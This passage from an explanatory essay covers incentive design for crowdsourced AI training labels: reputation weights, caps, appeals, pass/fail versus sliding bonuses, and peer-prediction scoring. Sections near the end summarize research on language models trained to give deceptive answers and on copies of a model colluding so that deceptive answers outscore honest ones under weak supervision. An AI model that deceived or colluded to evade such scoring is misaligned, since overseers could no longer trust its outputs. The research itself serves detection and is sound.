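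Whether to publish the weighting rule therefore depends on the rule. If the developer has later outcomes and uses a proper scoring rule, publishing it should encourage honesty, but the gold questions should stay secret. If the weights depend on agreement, publishing the rule shows raters that they can gain weight by predicting the crowd. Keeping it secret only delays this problem, so the developer would do better to base more of the score on trusted answers.

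### Caps on influence

A cap on weights limits how much influence a rater can gain from a good reputation. If no weight can exceed 2, the campaigner with a reliability of 0.95 can no longer outvote two raters at 0.8. When all three are honest and make independent errors, the cap lowers the accuracy of their combined answer only from 95% to 94.4%. The loss of accuracy is much larger when the two less reliable raters make the same mistake and the best rater doesn't, as on the ibuprofen question.

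*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems* (2008) describes a more flexible design called the Influence Limiter, which limits the total net damage a rater can do over time instead of setting a fixed cap on every item. Raters who have provided useful information gain more influence, so the system ignores less of what they know. The design requires some way to measure whether a rating helped, which brings back the need for an outcome.

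This protection also loses useful information. According to a research summary from IGERT, a US graduate training program, any recommender that can withstand n fake accounts must, in the worst case, discard some information from each genuine rater, and the amount grows with the logarithm of n. Preparing for 1,000 fake accounts instead of ten would roughly triple the loss. That increase is modest for a user who rates hundreds of items, but it could be most of the information a developer gets from someone who rates five.

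A person can get around a per-account cap by using several accounts. Capping a whole group of accounts, such as all those that share a payment address, would help, but it would also limit honest people who live together.

### Slow or fast updates

Suppose that after each checked label, a developer moves a rater's estimated reliability a fixed fraction of the way toward 1 if the label was correct or toward 0 if it was wrong. If the fraction is 1% and a rater estimated at 0.95 starts lying on every item, the estimate takes 64 checked labels to fall to 0.5. With a fraction of 10%, it takes seven. But the faster estimate fluctuates more. For an honest rater who is right 95% of the time, its typical error is 5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the slower one.

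Slow updates also protect established raters from better newcomers. In Hao and Duan's system, a more accurate newcomer overtakes an established rater after at most

ln(old rater's weight / newcomer's weight) / (α × accuracy gap)

updates, where the accuracy gap is the difference between their average squared errors. With 50 raters and α set for 500 rounds, a newcomer with a tenth of the weight and an accuracy gap of 0.1 could need up to 277 updates. If the developer updates weights once a week, that is more than five years, while a typical data contract lasts about six weeks. Updating daily or after each batch would help, provided that trusted outcomes arrive that often.

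A developer could lower weights quickly and restore them slowly, so that raters who build a good reputation and then exploit it would lose influence sooner and for longer. The same rule would also penalize an honest rater more for an unlucky week.

### Appeals and who assigns the items

Even a good monitoring system will penalize many honest raters if it runs often enough. If each honest rater had a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, and errors were independent from month to month, 46% would face at least one false alarm within a year. Appeals give these raters an alternative to quitting or opening a new account.

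An expert can review an appeal quickly by checking only items on which the rater disagreed with the crowd. Suppose an informed dissenter is right on 90% of those items and a careless rater on 20%. If the expert checks five and requires at least three correct labels, 99% of informed dissenters and 6% of careless raters will pass. The developer should draw the five items at random, because a rater who chose them could hide the bad labels. If the physician's appeal succeeds, the developer also learns that the generalists' labels about ibuprofen are wrong.

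The campaigner could pass such an appeal if most of the disputed items concerned other topics. To prevent this, the developer can draw the items from the subject on which the rater was down-weighted. Assigning ordinary items at random also helps, because it keeps the campaigner from seeking out questions about painkillers.

Whoever decides which people rate which items can also influence the results. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) simulated this using 48 people's ratings of hazards in road videos. The simulated collector used past ratings to predict who would give high or low scores, and assigned videos accordingly. Everyone rated honestly and did the same amount of work, yet the choice of assignments could raise or lower a trained model's predicted ratings by about 3.5 points out of 100. The collector had less influence when a public rule that ignored past ratings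 fixed some of the assignments in advance.

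## Paying for informed answers without an answer key

Most paid raters probably care more about their pay than about how much their labels count, so a developer can try to get careful work by paying more for labels that look careful or informed. If the developer has gold questions or repeated items, it can base bonuses on those. Otherwise it has to base them on what other raters say, which is hard to do without paying people to conform.

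### A pass mark or a sliding scale

A pass/fail bonus pays a fixed sum to every rater who passes enough checks, while a sliding scale pays in proportion to the share passed. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare both with an ideal in which the developer can see exactly how careful a rater is and pays a fixed wage for the right amount of care.

Real checks cover only a sample of labels, so even a careful rater's pay depends partly on luck. Most people prefer a certain $20 to a coin flip between nothing and $40, so the developer has to pay extra to make up for the risk. This extra cost is roughly proportional to the variance of the rater's pay and is the main shortfall from the ideal.

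On a sliding scale, pay follows the average of n check results, and the variance of that average shrinks like 1/n. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no other pay rule closes the gap at a faster rate. With a pass/fail bonus, the gap shrinks only like 1/√(n log n), because raters adjust their effort to the pass mark. A rater far above the mark will almost certainly pass, so they can cut back on effort with almost no risk. They keep cutting back until the expected loss of bonus from taking slightly less care outweighs the effort saved, which happens just above the mark.

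The rate follows from where the rater stops adding care. Suppose their true pass rate on single checks is z standard errors above the pass mark. A little more care then raises the chance of getting the bonus in proportion to √n × exp(-z²/2). The rater stops when this gain balances the cost of the extra care, which doesn't depend on n, so exp(-z²/2) is about 1/√n and z is about √(log n). The chance of failing is about exp(-z²/2)/z, which gives 1/√(n log n).

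In the repeat test with δ = 0.1, a rater who is careful on 80% of items matches their earlier label 86% of the time. Suppose the burden of care rises with the square of the share of items handled carefully, and that at 80%, the rater would give up 1% of the bonus to avoid one more percentage point of care.

| Repeated items | Pass mark that keeps care at 80% | Chance of failing anyway | Variance of pass/fail pay (100 items = 1) | Variance of sliding-scale pay (100 items = 1) |
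|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 3.6% | 1 | 1 |
| 400 | 82% | 1.5% | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 1,600 | 84% | 0.7% | 0.21 | 0.06 |

The pass mark has to rise with the number of checks. If the developer raised the number of checks from 100 to 1,600 but kept the pass mark at 80%, the rater would do best by taking care on about 72% of items, down from 80%.

Liu, Cai and colleagues prove the same 1/√(n log n) rate for a much wider class of tests, so a cleverer way of estimating a rater's care wouldn't remove the problem, but more informative checks do help. Under the formulas in the paper by Liu, Wang and colleagues, a sliding scale based on expert checks with c = 0.3 would need about 18 times as many checks as one based on these repeats.

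The ranking depends on the assumptions. If raters could choose among only a few levels of effort, they couldn't ease off slightly, and a 2023 result by Frick and colleagues shows that pass/fail bonuses would then be best. If raters didn't mind risk, a sliding scale could reach the ideal with any number of checks. Neither paper by Liu and coauthors includes an experiment comparing the labels that real, paid raters produce under the two rules.

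### Why paying for agreement fails

Bonuses for answering repeated questions the same way reward consistency rather than knowledge, and gold questions require someone to know the answers. Peer prediction needs no answer key because it scores a rater by how their answers relate to other raters' answers.

The simplest version is output agreement, which pays two raters whenever they give the same answer. The ESP game, a 2004 computer game for labeling images, worked this way. It fails when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose raters check whether responses follow a style rule, the true answer is "yes" for 90% of them, and each rater is right 80% of the time. An honest rater says "yes" to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of responses. Two honest raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A rater who says "yes" to everything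 without reading agrees with an honest peer 74% of the time, and two such raters always agree.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a repair for yes/no questions in 2013. It needs two raters who share at least one item and have each labeled other items too. The developer picks a shared item at random, and also one other item from each rater, making sure that these two are different. Both raters get

score = (1 if their labels on the shared item agree) - (1 if their labels on the two different items agree)

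Labels on different items can agree only because both raters tend to give the same answer in general. Subtracting that agreement leaves the part that comes from looking at the same item. With an honest peer, the expected scores are:

| Strategy | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 68.0% | 61.5% | 0.065 |
| Always "yes" | 74.0% | 74.0% | 0 |
| Always "no" | 26.0% | 26.0% | 0 |
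| Random, with 74% "yes" | 61.5% | 61.5% | 0 |

The repair also helps raters who notice things that most peers miss. The earlier rater was 80% sure that a response contained a subtle medical error but expected only 30% of peers to flag it, so scoring by plain agreement rewarded saying "no error". If peers flag 15% of responses overall, flagging this one now has an expected score of 0.30 - 0.15 = 0.15, compared with 0.70 - 0.85 = -0.15 for saying "no error".

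The rule doesn't help the physician with the ibuprofen question. Generalists pick the cautious response only 20% of the time, and if the two responses appear in random order, labels on different items match half the time. Picking the cautious response therefore scores 0.20 - 0.50 = -0.30, and picking the friendly one scores 0.30. The rule rewards a correct dissenting answer only if peers are at least slightly more likely than usual to give that answer when it is correct.

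### The correlated agreement mechanism

With more than two possible answers, rewarding only exact agreement is too strict. If one grader gives an essay 1 out of 5, a second grader is more likely than usual to give it a 1 or a 2. Two graders could then raise their own scores by both reporting 1 whenever they think an essay deserves a 1 or a 2.

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, remove this incentive by changing what counts as agreement. For each pair of answers i and j, the developer calculates

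Δ(i,j) = P(one rater says i and the other says j on the same item) - P(i) × P(j)

The correlated agreement mechanism counts two answers as agreeing if Δ is positive, meaning they appear together more often than by chance. If Δ is positive for a 1 and a 2, they already count as agreeing, so graders gain nothing by merging them.

The change matters in practice because the exact-match rule needs every pair of different answers to have a negative Δ, and this condition often fails. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave one another on 104 questions. The condition held for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with more. Preference scales that run from "slightly better" to "much better" probably have the same problem.

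The drawback is that the mechanism no longer rewards some distinctions. If "ape" and "monkey" are related to other answers in the same way, the mechanism treats them as interchangeable, and a rater earns no less by calling every ape a monkey.

Shnayder and colleagues prove that no combination of strategies gives the raters a higher expected score under the mechanism than everyone reporting honestly, and that honesty scores strictly more than any combination in which at least one rater ignores the item. They call this property informed truthfulness. Some strategies can tie with honesty, such as both raters swapping "yes" and "no" throughout.

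The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Items are statistically alike, and raters can't tell which ones the developer will use for the bonus or the penalty.
- A rater who makes an effort gets one impression of the item, the one the developer intended, and a rater who makes none gets no information.
- The developer knows which pairs of answers go together, or has enough labels to estimate it.
- Raters care only about their expected pay, which rises in proportion to the score.

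The paper's bound on the number of items needed to estimate the pairs grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so by that bound a five-point scale needs about 16 times as many items as a yes/no question. The last assumption excludes the campaigner against painkillers, who would give up some pay to change the model.

### When pay isn't proportional to the score

A developer who uses peer prediction may want to pay a bonus only to raters who score above a cutoff. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that honesty can then no longer be the best strategy, even if it has the highest expected score.

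They use a case with only two items, each serving once as the bonus item and once as the penalty item. With the numbers from the style-rule example, an honest rater's average score is 1 with probability 11.6%, 0 with probability 83.3%, and -1 with probability 5.1%. The mean is 0.065, as before. A rater who always says "yes" without reading always scores 0. If everyone who scores at least 0 gets a bonus, the honest rater gets it 95% of the time, and the rater who always says "yes" gets it every time.

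Zhang, Pennock and colleagues therefore propose a stronger requirement. A mechanism is stochastically dominant truthful if, when the peer is honest, no strategy gives a rater a better chance than honesty of reaching any given score. Honesty is then best under any payment that rises with the score. They find that none of the simple mechanisms they examine meets this requirement without strong assumptions about how raters' answers are related.

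A lottery can fix this. The developer rescales a rater's score to lie between 0 and 1 and uses it as the probability of winning a prize. A rater who wants the prize then wants the highest expected score, so honesty is again the best strategy. But a single draw discards most of what the developer has learned about the rater. Splitting the items into groups and running a small lottery for each recovers part of the loss. With these smaller lotteries, the correlated agreement score responds to a change in effort about half as strongly, relative to its random variation, as it did without a lottery.

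For questions with two answers, the paper offers the enforced agreement mechanism, which needs no lottery. The developer decides in advance how many of a rater's labels will count as "yes", say 74 out of 100. If the rater says "yes" 80 times, the developer picks six of those labels at random and scores them as "no". The rater's score is the number of labels that match a peer's after any changes. In the style-rule example, an honest rater matches on about 67 items. One who says "yes" to everything has 26 labels flipped and matches on about 62.

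The proof requires only that a peer is more likely to say "yes" when the rater sees "yes", and likewise for "no". It doesn't extend to three or more answers, where a rater who systematically swaps answers can have a better chance of reaching some cutoffs.

In simulations with 50 raters, the developer paid a bonus to those who scored above a cutoff at the 75th percentile. Enforced agreement got a given level of effort for the least money. Cutoffs had a larger advantage over sliding scales when the developer wanted more effort. This seems to contradict Liu, Wang and colleagues, but the assumptions differ. The simulated raters didn't mind risk, and their pay could never be negative, so a sliding scale steep enough to motivate them would probably need a high base payment to keep the lowest scorers' pay from falling below zero.

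### Discounting what an AI model would have said

Correlated agreement fails badly when raters copy the same AI model. In the earlier case, three raters copy an AI that is right 70% of the time, two independent experts are right 85% of the time, and half of the responses contain errors. Any two copiers agree on every shared item and on half of the pairs of different items, so they score 0.5. The two experts score only 0.245.

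Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapt the mechanism to this problem:

1. The developer has an AI model label the same items.
2. The developer sorts the items into groups by the AI's answer.
3. Within each group, a rater gains a point for agreeing with a random peer on an item, and loses a point if the same label agrees with the peer's label on another item from that group.
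4. The rater's final score averages these results, with each group counting in proportion to how common the AI's answer is.

A copier gives the same answer to every item in a group, so the gains and losses cancel. Experts still agree more often on the same item than on different ones, because they know something the AI's answer doesn't reveal. For the five raters, the average expected scores against a random peer are:

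| Rater | Correlated agreement | Conditioned on the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0.32 | 0 |
| Expert | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The experts' score falls because three of their four possible peers are copiers, who now contribute nothing.

The example assumes that the developer's AI gives the same answers as the copiers' AI, but two runs of one model can differ. To guard against every kind of cheating, the developer's AI answer would have to contain all the information a cheater's AI answer gives about the truth and about other cheaters' answers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this condition with five language models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and found that it generally did not hold, even when the developer and the cheater used the same model.

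A weaker condition is enough for simpler cheating, in which a rater judges some items honestly and copies or guesses on the rest. After the developer accounts for the AI's answer, two honest human labels must still be more closely related to each other than an AI label is to a human label or to another AI label. This held on the datasets tested when the developer used the same model as the cheaters. If the developer doesn't know which model the cheaters used, the paper suggests scoring each rater against several models and keeping the lowest score.

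The tests used two collections of human labels. In one, five raters each judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, two ordinary raters and two experts compared pairs of AI responses on 10,461 items. The researchers replaced some raters with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% mostly gave the most common label. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen original rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, averaged over many mixtures:

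| Task | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Dawid-Skene | Conditioned on GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 66% | 84% | 81% | 85% |
| Offensiveness | 80% | 92% | 89% | 94% |
| Toxicity | 60% | 89% | 85% | 91% |
| Preference comparisons | 65% | 70% | 68% | 85% |

The gain was small on the comments but large on the preference comparisons. In the least favorable tenth of mixtures for the comparisons, correlated agreement and Dawid-Skene fell to 43% or below, worse than a coin flip, while the conditioned version fell to 77% or below. AI labels for half the items were enough for the conditioned version to beat ordinary correlated agreement in nearly every case.

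The conditioned mechanism can't detect a rater who judges an item carefully and then combines that judgment with the AI's answer, for example by reporting an error if either the rater or the AI flags one. Zhang, Pang and colleagues construct a case in which two raters who do this outscore two honest ones. The mechanism is also less useful when there are few copiers or each uses a different model, because Dawid-Skene can then identify them as outliers.

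The paper also warns that the method assumes human judgment is the standard. This limit has become more important as AI models have improved. If the AI's answer correctly includes the interaction between ibuprofen and lisinopril and most raters don't know about it, the raters would agree with each other on a mistake the AI didn't make, and the mechanism would pay them for that agreement.

### Peer prediction for language models

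The same idea can score AI models whose answers nobody can check. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), several language models answer a question, and a small model predicts one model's answer before and after reading another's. The model whose answer it read gets

score = ln P(other answer, after reading) - ln P(other answer, before reading)

If reading one answer raises the predicted probability of the other from 10% to 30%, the score is 1.10. If the probability falls from 10% to 5%, the score is -0.69. The small model only has to capture how the answers relate, not which one is right.

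Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, favoring the one with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the model computing the scores had only 135 million parameters. Peer prediction also worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

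Peer prediction often detected deception better when the predicting model was much weaker than the models it scored. Direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked even against models more than 100 times the predictor's size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak predictor can't solve the problem itself, so it relies heavily on the answer it reads, and a misleading answer hurts its prediction more.

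Stronger predictors could produce misleading scores. In one test, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a predictor of 0.5 billion parameters, but -0.16 with one of 7 billion. Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, but a negative one means that wrong answers scored higher on average. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and -0.56 in general knowledge. A developer would need some questions with known answers to find out where the method works.

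### Other ways for raters to coordinate

Under any peer prediction rule, raters can settle into a pattern in which answers carry no information and nobody gains by being the only honest one. Correlated agreement pays less for this than for honesty, but doesn't prevent it. According to Shnayder and colleagues, experiments have given mixed results on how much it matters. A 2014 study by Gao and colleagues found compelling evidence of the problem, while one by Faltings and colleagues that year didn't see it. The second study's questions had many possible answers, which makes it harder for raters to converge on one. In simulations where people gradually switch to whatever pays best, honesty was much more stable under rules that pay more for it.

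A larger danger is that raters coordinate on something real but irrelevant. Suppose raters compare two responses in random order and always pick the longer one. They agree on every shared item and on half of the pairs of different items, so each scores 0.5, while honest raters with 80% accuracy score 0.18. Raters could do this without conspiring, because length is easy to see and many people already associate it with quality. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge this problem with peer prediction in general, and give the example of students grading essays by length. They exclude it from their theorem by assuming that raters notice only what the developer asked about. Conditioning could help too, if the developer grouped comparisons by which response is longer.

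Raters who do conspire can use a rule that no developer would think to check, such as answering "yes" whenever the prompt starts with a letter from the first half of the alphabet. Assigning peers at random doesn't stop raters who share the rule in a group chat. Models can collude as well. Qiu and colleagues tested four copies of Llama 3.1 8B with a 7-billion-parameter predictor. Honest answers scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller predictor, honest answers still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

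Gold questions are a direct defense against the alphabet rule, because a rater who follows it gets about half of them wrong. Shnayder and colleagues cite a proposal by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown to check a random fraction of answers against the truth instead of using peer prediction. The proposal's title includes the claim that peer prediction "makes things worse".

### Noisy scores and small payments

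An honest rater in the style-rule example averages only 0.065 points per scored item, but each item's score is 1, 0 or -1. Over 25 items, about as many as the average HelpSteer3 rater labeled, an honest rater would have a total score below zero about a quarter of the time. Distinguishing this rater from one who always says "yes", with a 5% chance of error each way, would take about 1,100 scored items, or about 160 if "yes" and "no" were equally common. Averaging over many penalty items, as Shnayder and colleagues suggest, reduces the noise, but a rater with two dozen labels would still get a very uncertain score.

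The noise makes it expensive to pay for effort. Suppose careful reading takes two minutes per item, and the rater values that time at $1. To make reading worthwhile, the developer has to pay about $15 per point. An honest rater would then gain $15 on 26% of items and lose $15 on 20%, for an average gain of about $1 per item. Crowdsourcing platforms generally don't allow negative pay, and guaranteeing at least zero on every item would cost another $15 per item. Paying on the total for a large batch would reduce the need for that guarantee, but the rater would have to wait longer and trust the developer's arithmetic.

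Raters also have to believe that honesty pays. Shnayder and colleagues avoid asking them to predict other people's answers, because people are bad at reasoning about probabilities. They argue that raters don't need to understand the calculation as long as they trust that the developer has set it up correctly. That may be optimistic, because a rater who hears that pay depends on other people's answers could easily conclude that the safe choice is whatever most people would say, which is often a mistake under correlated agreement. The developer could tell raters that careful, honest answers earn the most on average, but on the ibuprofen question a physician would soon discover that this isn't true.
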